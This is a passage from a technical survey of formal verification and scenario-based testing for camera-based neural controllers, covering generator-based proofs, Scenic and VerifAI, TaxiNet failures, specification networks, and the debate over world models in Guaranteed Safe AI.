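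The procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and falsified 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. It spent about 1,030 of those hours on the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left undecided. All but one of these turned out to be safe, so almost all of them had been undecided because of the earlier method's limitations, not because the controller was unsafe.

The backward analysis settled 3,774 cells, including all 2,669 from the earlier proof. Almost the same number of cells are safe under any braking command, so these proofs probably depend on the equations of motion alone. Only the other 2,762 proofs give information about the networks. Forward analysis and splitting supplied all but three of them, and unrolling supplied those three. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why unrolling helps so little.

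The grey generator also adds very little variation. It is a GAN with four latent variables, which were drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, but the proof limits each to between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws. The complete result therefore covers hardly more than one image per distance.

### A generator with the sun as an input

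Akinwande and colleagues also built a new generator, which they call a stochastic world model. A world model is a learned model of what a system's sensors record. Theirs is stochastic because the same state can produce different images. All of this variation comes from latent variables that represent physical quantities. The colour braking model has one such variable, the sun's height above the horizon, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

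The model first turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 grid with 32 values at each point. Three layers then double the resolution in turn, to 32 by 32, and a final layer produces the colours. The sun's height $z$ enters twice near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation:

$$h \;\to\; (1+\gamma(z))\,h+\beta(z).$$

Here $h$ is one channel of the developing image, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. They scale and shift the whole channel uniformly. Both start at zero, so the model depends only on the state when training begins. This design favors models in which the state determines where objects are and the sun determines how they look.

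But this simplicity limits the lighting. At a fixed state, each colour value is a quadratic function of the sun's height, passed through the S-shaped function tanh. A point on the road can therefore brighten and then darken as the sun rises, but it can't alternate several times, as it might when the shadow of a railing passes over it.

Verifiers can already bound the weighted sums, ReLUs and tanh. The model also uses batch normalisation, which rescales values during training but becomes a fixed scale and shift afterwards. Akinwande and colleagues avoid other kinds of normalisation because they divide by a number that depends on the input, which loosens the bounds.

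The remaining difficulty is the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$, since both vary. A standard method, the McCormick relaxation, uses the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Suppose a factor $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and a feature $h$ between 1 and 2. Then $(a-0.8)(h-1)\ge 0$ and $(1.2-a)(h-1)\ge 0$, which rearrange to

$$a+0.8h-0.8\;\le\; ah\;\le\; a+1.2h-1.2.$$

At $a=1$ and $h=1.5$, the true value is 1.5, and the bounds are 1.4 and 1.6. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter of its size.

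The researchers recorded 13,056 training frames from 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, with the sun fixed during each drive. The model learns to reproduce each frame from the recorded state and sun height. It has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. The researchers never adjusted it to suit the controller or the verifier, which makes the proof more credible.

### How faithful the images are

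They compared the generators on 2,487 frames from drives that they had kept out of the world model's training. One measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values. The other, structural similarity (SSIM), is the similarity score from the runway comparison. It compares small windows of two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

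The $\mu$ terms are the windows' average brightnesses, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much their light and dark areas coincide. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

RMSE and SSIM can disagree. Suppose half the pixels in a window have the value 0.4 and half 0.6. A uniform grey copy at 0.5 and a copy with every pixel 0.1 brighter both have an RMSE of 0.1, but the SSIM is about 0.08 for the grey copy and about 0.98 for the brighter one.

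| Images and generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grey, world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour, GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour, world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are clearly better on these frames, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Their training directly rewards a high SSIM, and their training frames come from the same set of drives as the test frames, whereas the GANs were trained on other, unpublished frames. The colour world model is also given the true height of the sun for each test frame, while the GANs' latent variables are fixed at the centre of their range.

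Even the best RMSE is about 30 brightness steps on the usual 255-step scale, similar to the error of the airport scene built from Gaussian splats. The most complete proof is for the grey benchmark, which was fully decided, but its images came from the least faithful generator in the table, the GAN with an SSIM of 0.449.

### The colour result and the substituted network

The researchers did not have enough GPU memory to verify the colour GAN. Using the world model instead, they decided over 80 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, proving 4,677 and falsifying 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. Since only about 3,780 cells are safe under any command, about 900 of the proofs must depend on the images.

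They also replaced the network that estimates distance. The original design uses attention, which verifiers cannot bound efficiently, so the main result uses a smaller convolutional network. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the attention network. The proof therefore applies to a car with less accurate distance estimates than the one in the benchmark.

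Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and their fidelity tests use simulated frames. They also don't claim that the bounds account for rounding errors in the software that computes them.

### One image for each state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latent variables altogether. Their generator produces exactly one image for each state, so nobody has to choose a range for variables without a physical meaning. If $I$ is the real image, $\hat I$ the generated one and $C$ the controller, training minimises

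$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i(\hat I_i-I_i)^2+\lambda\,\|C(\hat I)-C(I)\|^2.$$

The first term is the error over the $N$ pixels, with larger weights $w_i$ on dark pixels, where the important objects usually are in the tests. The second penalises images that lead the controller to a different action. This second term makes the simulated behaviour more accurate, but it ties the generator to one controller, and an image can still be wrong in ways that this controller ignores.

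Across four systems, including a braking car in CARLA, the calculated sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller with Geng and colleagues' model than with a GAN. Part of this advantage comes from considering only one image per state, which makes the problem easier. Such a proof doesn't show whether the car would stop in different light, and the researchers acknowledge that their model may perform poorly under large lighting changes.

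In an early version of their paper, the researchers tried to connect the generator to the original system statistically, using conformal prediction. They ran both systems from the same random starting states and recorded the largest gap between the two trajectories in each pair. With 99 pairs, the largest gap in a new pair has at least a 95 per cent probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap. They then widened the calculated set by that gap.

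For a simulated cart that balances a pole, this step reduced the certified share of successful cells from 85 to 13 per cent. For a car climbing a hill, the share fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. The "real" images in these tests also came from a simulator. The later version of the paper, which includes the braking test, leaves this step to future work.

Conformal prediction can also be used without generated images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that the validity of generative surrogates "remains in question". They instead set a statistical limit on the perception network's error for each region of the state space. If a distance estimate is accurate to 0.3 metres nearby but only to 2 metres farther away, the proof can use the smaller error nearby instead of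 2 metres everywhere. Like the error table for TaxiNet, this method depends on representative recordings.

### What a named latent variable adds

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that latent variables without a physical meaning limit a model's usefulness for safety verification. The taxiing generator's range had the same problem. Sun height has a physical meaning, so an engineer can compare a range of 0 to 90 degrees with an operational design domain, and recreate a failure by setting the simulator's sun to the same height.

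The name also lets readers notice omissions that they could not have noticed from the latent range of a GAN. The colour model doesn't vary the sun's compass direction or the rain, although rain was the changing condition in the study that introduced the braking system. It also leaves out night driving.

However, as with the lane-marking generator, correct labels don't guarantee correct images, and the model could still draw a low sun badly.

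### Light that can change at every step

The sun's position stayed fixed during each training drive, but in the proof it can change at every step, even from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. The latent variables of the taxiing generator can also change at every step. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, require physically interpretable latent variables to match physical quantities and to change over time in a physically valid way. The braking model meets only the first requirement.

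This freedom does not weaken a successful proof, because the permitted sequences include every drive under steady light. But it can make a safe car impossible to verify. If a low sun causes the largest overestimate of distance at every point of the approach, the worst sequence is a drive under a steady low sun, and the extra freedom makes no difference. If instead a low sun causes an overestimate at 40 metres and a high sun causes one at 20 metres, the verifier must allow both errors in one drive, although no real drive would contain both.

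A falsified cell needs a similar check, since the collision may happen only if the light flickers from one step to the next. Random searches can miss real collisions if they choose a new sun height at every step. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error only when the sun is below 10 degrees, and a collision requires ten such errors in a row. Independent draws would produce this sequence about once in 3.5 billion attempts, whereas choosing one height per drive would produce it once in nine.

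One remedy is to add the sun's height to the state as a third variable that stays constant while the car brakes. Dividing the height into nine bands of 10 degrees would turn the 10,000 cells into 90,000, so the computation could take about nine times as long. But the result would show the sun heights at which the simulated car can stop safely from each distance and speed.

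## Describing scenes in a programming language: Scenic and VerifAI

The braking proofs relied on generators small enough to verify. Flight and driving simulators draw far more detailed pictures, with clouds, rain and moving shadows, but current verifiers cannot bound the simulators' output. Engineers can still define exactly which scenes the simulator should draw and search those scenes for failures.

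Scenic is a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Fremont and Yue (2018) introduced it for still scenes in *Scenic*, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added moving objects in a longer paper, also titled *Scenic*. Each scene consists of a list of objects, with their positions, headings and other properties, and general settings such as the weather. A simulator turns this description into images.

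In Scenic, a car stands on a road and faces the direction of traffic unless the program specifies otherwise, so about 20 lines are enough to describe a traffic jam. If a computer instead placed 12 cars independently and chose every property at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) adds exact three-dimensional shapes.

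### A program for a runway

The following program describes an aircraft at the start of a taxiing test.

```
model scenic.simulators.xplane.model

param hour = Range(6, 18)
param rain = Discrete({0: 3, 0.5: 1})

x = Range(-8, 8)
turn = Range(-30, 30)

ego = new Plane at (x, Range(0, 2000)), facing turn deg

require abs(x) < 5 or abs(turn) < 10
```

The first line loads Scenic's library for the flight simulator X-Plane. The library defines the object `Plane` but cannot add other objects, so the program could not include a second aircraft crossing the runway.

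The two `param` lines set conditions for the whole scene. `Range` draws the hour uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. `Discrete` chooses between no rain and 50 per cent rain with weights of 3 and 1, so each scene has a one in four chance of rain. Scenic only passes these values to X-Plane, so a working program would use X-Plane's names for the settings.

The next two lines sample the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. The `ego` line places the aircraft with these values somewhere along the first 2,000 metres of the runway. The simulator renders the scene from the position of the object named `ego`.

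The last line is a hard requirement that the aircraft start less than 5 metres from the centreline or less than 10 degrees off course. If a draw breaks this rule, Scenic discards it and draws again.

A hard requirement determines which scenes are possible and the distributions determine how often each one occurs, but discarding scenes also changes these frequencies. Of all draws, 37.5 per cent start more than 5 metres out, and only a third of those pass. Scenic keeps three-quarters of all draws, so the share starting more than 5 metres out falls to 16.7 per cent. A proof over all scenes would depend only on which scenes are possible, but a failure rate also depends on how often each one occurs. Scenic's *Syntax Guide* also lists soft requirements, such as `require[0.9]`, which requires a condition to hold with a probability of at least 0.9.

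### Searching for failures with VerifAI

VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit that simulates such scenes and checks each run against a property. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it works with any simulator that can receive a scene and return a record of what happened.

The user can write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time. For example, Boeing required its experimental taxiing system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If $p$ is the distance from the line, this is

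$$\Box\,(|p|\le 1.5),$$

where the box means "at all times". An aircraft that starts 8 metres out cannot meet this requirement, so the study of that system mostly uses a weaker one:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|p|\le 1.5).$$

The diamond means "at some time in the first 10 seconds", so the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line by then and stay there for the rest of the run.

VerifAI also scores how close each run came to violating the property. This score, called the robustness $\rho$, is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For a run of 30 seconds, the score for the weaker requirement simplifies to

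$$\rho = 1.5-\max_{10\le t\le 30}|p(t)|.$$

If the aircraft strays at most 1.1 metres from the line after the first 10 seconds, the score is 0.4. If it strays up to 1.4 metres, the score is 0.1. Both runs pass, but the second is closer to failure, so scenes like the second are worth testing.

Passive samplers, such as random sampling and the evenly spread Halton sequence, choose scenes without using the scores. Active samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scenes. A Scenic program can allow this by leaving some parameters for VerifAI to set. One active method, cross-entropy sampling, gradually shifts probability towards the parameter values that gave the lowest scores. Suppose it divides the runway into ten equal sections and tests 100 scenes. If seven of the ten lowest scores come from one section, it might raise that section's probability from 10 to 40 per cent in the next round.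 Another method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model of the score from earlier runs and uses it to choose the next scene.

Active search works best when near-failures surround the failures. If glare misleads a network only within a very narrow range of sun angles, and the aircraft steers perfectly just outside it, the scores outside that range don't help the search find the failure.

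VerifAI records the failures in a table with one column per scene parameter, so engineers can look for what the failures have in common. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found that the car's network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

### Boeing's taxiing network

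*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies both tools to TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. Boeing did not initially tell the academic researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

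Their Scenic program had six parameters: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. Two-thirds of the scenes were dry, and the others had 25 to 100 per cent rain. The ranges for time, position and heading were the same as in the program above. The researchers chose them so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

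Random sampling was enough to find many failures. TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in only 55.2 per cent of over 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway completely in 9.1 per cent.

The researchers plotted the scores against each parameter and identified several causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where the aircraft typically ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

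The third cause was harder to find. TaxiNet performed poorly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, the researchers wrote a program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, then ran it with X-Plane's shadows on and off. Without shadows, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared. This is strong evidence because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows.

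They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

To improve TaxiNet, the researchers trained it again on images from Scenic programs, without enlarging the training set.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
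|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the new images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Even with the network in the last row, the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line near the intersection, though it now rarely left the runway. This network also did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

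Adding more examples of a known failure could even make the network worse. The researchers took the network that passed 82 per cent of runs, added 20 per cent more images and continued training. Extra random scenes raised the pass rate to 85 per cent, but extra scenes from the intersection lowered it to 73 per cent.

The retraining images came from the same program as the test scenes, or from a variant of it, so the improvement may be smaller at another airport or with a real camera. Even the best version failed one run in seven, which the researchers say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. But the search covered weather, times of day and parts of the runway that the proof over generated runway images left out.

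### From the simulator to a test track

A failure in a simulator may not happen in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues investigated this with a real self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of a test site in California and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at both the real site and the digital one. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and then continued.

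The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The property required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent violated it. The team then chose seven cases to test on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
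|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of eight track runs (62.5 per cent), and one run ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs that simulation had predicted to be safe, 14 were safe on the track. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce such a strong association less than once in a hundred times. The recurrence rate is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 to 92 per cent, and the eight runs repeat only two cases.

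The simulator was less reliable at predicting distances. In one case, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres of the dummy in one track run. Track conditions also varied, partly because the team had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs again with the timings recorded on the track. The simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure of the worst deviation in position or timing. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

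Apollo's recordings helped explain the six unsafe runs. In four, the software switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The software identified obstacles with a laser scanner, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether simulated camera images are realistic.

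### Where the formal part ends

Scenic's formal syntax determines which programs are valid, and its formal semantics determine the exact distribution each program defines. Temporal logic defines just as precisely whether a recorded run satisfies the property. The simulator has no comparable mathematical description that a verifier could use. To prove the taxiing requirement for every scene, a verifier would have to bound every pixel in every frame as the aircraft, light and shadows change. Even for still scenes made of Gaussian splats, the bounds are often loose for very small camera movements.

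VerifAI therefore produces counterexamples and statistics instead of a proof over all scenes. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people call such methods "semi-formal verification".

As with randomly chosen rotation angles, random runs can give an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated confidence, but only for scenes drawn from the distribution the program specifies. This calculation is not valid for runs chosen by an active search, because they are not a random sample.

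Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine proofs with random testing. In one example, a car brakes automatically, using the median of three distance estimates from a radar, a laser and a camera. If two estimates are within a metre of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third estimate is. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar when the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the laser when there is no rain or snow. A proof then covers the 35 per cent of scenes in which both guarantees apply. If tests show that the distance is accurate with probability at least $q$ in the other scenes, the overall probability is at least

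$$0.35+0.65\,q.$$

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee a safe distance with a probability of 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent from testing alone. Both figures hold with 99.8 per cent confidence if the assumptions about the sensors and brakes are correct. However, the example models the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise, so the guarantee does not cover a network that interprets images.

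### Finding the same scene in real recordings

Driving companies and researchers have large collections of labelled video. If some of it shows the same situation as a simulated failure, engineers can check whether the system also fails on the real images. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) presents a method for finding matching still scenes, and *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to video.

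Their algorithm compares the program with the labels, which record each object's position, heading, lane and manoeuvre. A stretch of video matches if the program could produce its first scene and allows everything the objects do afterwards. Suppose a program makes a car change lanes when it gets within a certain distance of a parked car, and picks that distance at random between 1 and 15 metres. When the cars are 20 metres apart, the moving car must stay in its lane. At 10 metres the program allows either action, because the car would stay in its lane if the chosen distance were 5 metres and change lanes if it were 12.

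Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a match exactly when the labels contain one. On 20 videos of traffic in Boston, it gave the right answer for 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. The comparison favours the algorithm, because it received the labels, while the two older language models had to identify the objects from the images. The algorithm's errors came from incorrect labels, such as one that changed from a left turn to a right turn while the car was turning left. The search also becomes slow with many objects. With eight, there are up to 40,320 ways to pair the program's objects with those in the video, and a search of that size exceeded the 10-second limit.

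Labels for camera recordings also need to include whatever caused the failure. If runway recordings were labelled only with position and heading, engineers could not use the labels to find the frames that contain the aircraft's shadow. If TaxiNet then performed well on all the frames with matching position and heading, the shadow problem could be an artefact of X-Plane, or the frames might contain no shadows.

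### Programs written by language models

Several projects use language models to write Scenic programs. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses them to turn one-paragraph descriptions of reported collisions into code. Most of these programs follow Scenic's syntax closely, but small errors remain, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviour. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes on this kind of task. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) lets the model look up relevant material and improve the program in several rounds. Other researchers use different scenario languages. Ničković's *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), for example, combines OpenSCENARIO with logic programming and motion planning.

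ScenicProver uses a language model to write proofs rather than scenes. In its second example, which involves a drone flying along a wall, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved, and the proof checker Lean rejects any invalid proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false theorem.

A scenario has no such check, because a valid program can still describe the wrong scenes. If a language model wrote `and` instead of `or` in the last line of the runway program, Scenic would still run it, but would keep only 21 per cent of the draws instead of 75, and no test would start more than 5 metres from the centreline. An engineer could catch the error by reading that line or by plotting the starting positions of a few hundred scenes.

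## What the cases share, and whether the specification problem has moved into the generator

A verifier takes its set of images as given, so a person or a trained model has to supply it. The table compares ten cases on this point. The last column lists what a user has to believe without proof, assuming the verifier works correctly.

| Case | What defines the images | Who or what sets the range | Images and network | Guarantee | Believed without proof |
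|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (DeepG) | formula for rotation and interpolation | researchers: ±10° | 32×32 colour; 45,216 neurons | proof | a tilted camera gives the same picture, including black corners |
| Hue (Semantify-NN) | colour formula | the verifier: the largest change it can prove | 32×32 colour; small networks | proof against one wrong label | real light shifts every pixel's hue equally |
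| Rotation (TSS) | formula for rotation and interpolation | researchers: ±30° | ImageNet photographs; large classifiers | statistical, 99.9% confidence | as for DeepG |
| Camera movement, flat scene | homography | researchers: up to 5° or 1 m | 28×28 and larger; competition networks | proof | the scene is flat and the camera model is right |
| Camera movement, splat scene | blobs that software fits to photographs | researchers: a path around the object | CIFAR-10 classifier | proof | the reconstruction matches the scene |
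| Turning head (GenProve) | autoencoder trained on faces | the codes of two photographs | 64×64; about 99,000 neurons with the decoder | proof for a share of the line | the line turns the head and changes nothing else |
| New lighting | model trained on pairs of photographs | the spread of the encoded pairs | 125×187 colour | statistical | the pairs represent the light that the camera will meet |
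| Taxiing aircraft | GAN trained on simulator frames | researchers, after the first results | 8×16 grey; eight layers with the generator | proof for the whole journey | the GAN draws every relevant frame at the right position |
| Braking car, colour | world model trained on simulator frames | researchers: sun at 0 to 90° | 32×32 colour; about 29,000 parameters in the generator | proof for 4,677 of 10,000 cells | real frames lead to the same braking as generated ones |
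| Taxiing aircraft (Scenic, VerifAI) | scenario program and flight simulator | the program's author | full-size colour; 24 layers | failures and pass rates | the simulator resembles the airport |

### Formulas, generators and programs

The formulas define their sets exactly, and an engineer can check them on paper. But they cover few of the changes that occur in camera images, and some depend on further conditions. For camera movement, Durand and colleagues assume an ideal pinhole camera, a known lens distortion that the software has already corrected, and a flat surface with nothing in front of it.

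Generators can cover changes that no formula describes, such as a turning head, but nobody has proved that any of these generators produces the images a camera would record. The splat scenes fall between formulas and generators, because software fits the blobs to photographs but an explicit formula turns them into an image.

Scenic programs are easier to read than a trained generator, and a regulator could object to a particular line, such as the one that sets the time of day. But current verifiers cannot bound the output of the simulator that renders the scenes, so the programs can be used to search for failures and estimate how often they occur, but not to prove that there are none.

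The guarantees also tend to weaken as the images get larger. A proof covers a whole taxiing journey on tiny greyscale frames, but the evidence for TaxiNet's full-size frames consists of test runs and measured error rates.

### The case that the problem has only moved

Katz and colleagues note that specifying the steering network's inputs directly would mean having to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Nobody can write that definition, so they use a generator instead. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A formula that captured every possible position, shape and angle of a stop sign would already be a stop-sign detector, so nobody would need to train a neural network to detect stop signs.

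But the generator, which turns positions into images, is also a neural network that learned from examples. If engineers don't trust the network that estimates positions, they have little reason to trust the generator. They also cannot prove the generator correct, because that would require the missing definition.

The proof also does not cover images that the generator cannot produce. A poor generator can therefore make a property easier to prove, because the proof has to cover fewer kinds of image. In the braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues settled completely, the generator's images hardly varied.

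In practice, the training data replace a written specification. The runway generator's training frames all came from one 200-metre stretch, and its two latent variables are meant to represent differences along that stretch, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Whoever chose the stretch therefore decided what the proof treats as a runway. The recall measure cannot correct a bad choice, because it relies on the training frames being representative.

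It helps to separate a specification's requirements from its assumptions about the inputs. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) sorts the correctness properties of neural networks into nine overlapping categories, according to Xie and colleagues. These include robustness, monotonicity, properties of a whole system over time, and assumptions about the inputs or their distribution. The wildfire detector's first requirement is a monotonicity property, and the requirement that an aircraft stay on the runway concerns a whole system over time. The generator is an assumption about the inputs. The objection that the specification problem has moved into the generator concerns this assumption, and proving the requirement gives no evidence that the assumption is true.

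### Using one network to specify another

Xie and colleagues accept that a learned model must replace the definition, and they make it an explicit part of the property. They call this model a specification network. If $f$ controls a car and $g$ detects stop signs, the requirement is

$$\text{if } g(x)=\text{yes},\ \text{then } f(x)=\text{decelerate}.$$

The verifier, an extension of Marabou, passes the same image to both networks and searches for an image on which $g$ answers "yes" but $f$ does not slow the car. It needs no generator, because $g$ recognises the relevant images instead of producing them.

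A poor specification network causes much the same problems as a poor generator. If $g$ never output "yes", the property would hold for every $f$. If $g$ classified random noise as a stop sign, the verifier could return that noise as a counterexample, even though it would not reveal a fault in $f$.

The tests used very small networks, with images of handwritten digits and of traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required the main network to recognise a class whenever the specification network did. For traffic signs, the verifier proved this for all ten classes, in five repetitions with different networks. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this success. For digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, when it ran out of time. The researchers had not trained any of the networks to satisfy the properties.

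Another property uses an autoencoder $g$ to restrict the proof to familiar images. An image counts as familiar if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$ when the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds it:

$$\max_i |x_i-g(x)_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

Without this condition, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked like the original data. With it, the published counterexamples were much more meaningful. The autoencoder for digits has 196 inputs but only ten neurons in its hidden layer, so all its outputs lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions, and every familiar image must lie within $\varepsilon$ of this surface.

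To avoid shared errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the main network, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks. Independent bodies could supply generators too. In the taxiing study, one team trained the generator, narrowed its range and ran the proof. An independent generator would still be unproved, but the developer could not adjust it to make the proof succeed.

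### World models, a criticism and a reply

Researchers have a similar dispute about advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In the taxiing proof, the generator and the equations of motion form the world model, and the specification requires the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

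Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 is no world model, and Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator like the runway GAN. Level 3 requires that human experts have fully audited the model, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of physical laws. A similar scale ranks safety specifications, and a logical formula with neural components, like the stop-sign rule, is at Level 4 of 7.

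In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to the whole approach: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing the dangers directly and asking why each one would or wouldn't occur.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software had no internal faults, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Perfect software would therefore still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

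*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model can be correct in predicting that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A proof based on a model is still valid if the model allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows some things that can't.

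This reply works for a measured limit on a camera's tilt, but not for the present image generators, because it depends on leaving out nothing real. The runway generator leaves out some real images, even though it also allows unrealistic sequences in which the image changes abruptly from one second to the next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda and describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still hard to construct.

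Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The argument is strongest here when the parameters have names, such as sun height, because readers can then see what the range omits. Other people can also measure the mistakes of a fixed generator. Katz and colleagues compared two ways of training their small generator and found signs of mode collapse with only one of them. A proof also makes the claim exact, whereas "tested on 10,000 images" leaves open which other images should give the same result.

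Counterexamples are useful even if the generator is imperfect, because engineers can try to reproduce them with a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems.

The specification problem has therefore moved into the generator, but in some cases it has also become easier to study. Engineers can measure how far real frames lie from generated ones, even though nobody can define every image that looks like a runway. For a generator with unnamed latent variables and no such measurements, the criticism that the problem has only moved seems largely right.

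### Proving a margin around each generated image

The set of generated images contains almost no exact copies of real frames. The runway generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly.

One remedy is to prove the property for every image within a margin $\delta$ of a generated one. If $G$ is the generator, $C$ the controller, $s$ the vehicle's state and $z$ the latent variables, the property becomes

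$$\text{for every } s\in B,\ z\in Z \text{ and } \|\eta\|_\infty\le\delta:\quad C\big(G(s,z)+\eta\big)\in Y(s).$$

The acceptable actions $Y(s)$ depend on the state because the right action changes as the vehicle moves. The proof covers a real frame if the generator, given the vehicle's true position and some permitted $z$, produces an image within $\delta$ of that frame. Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property is a similar requirement for sets learned from pairs.

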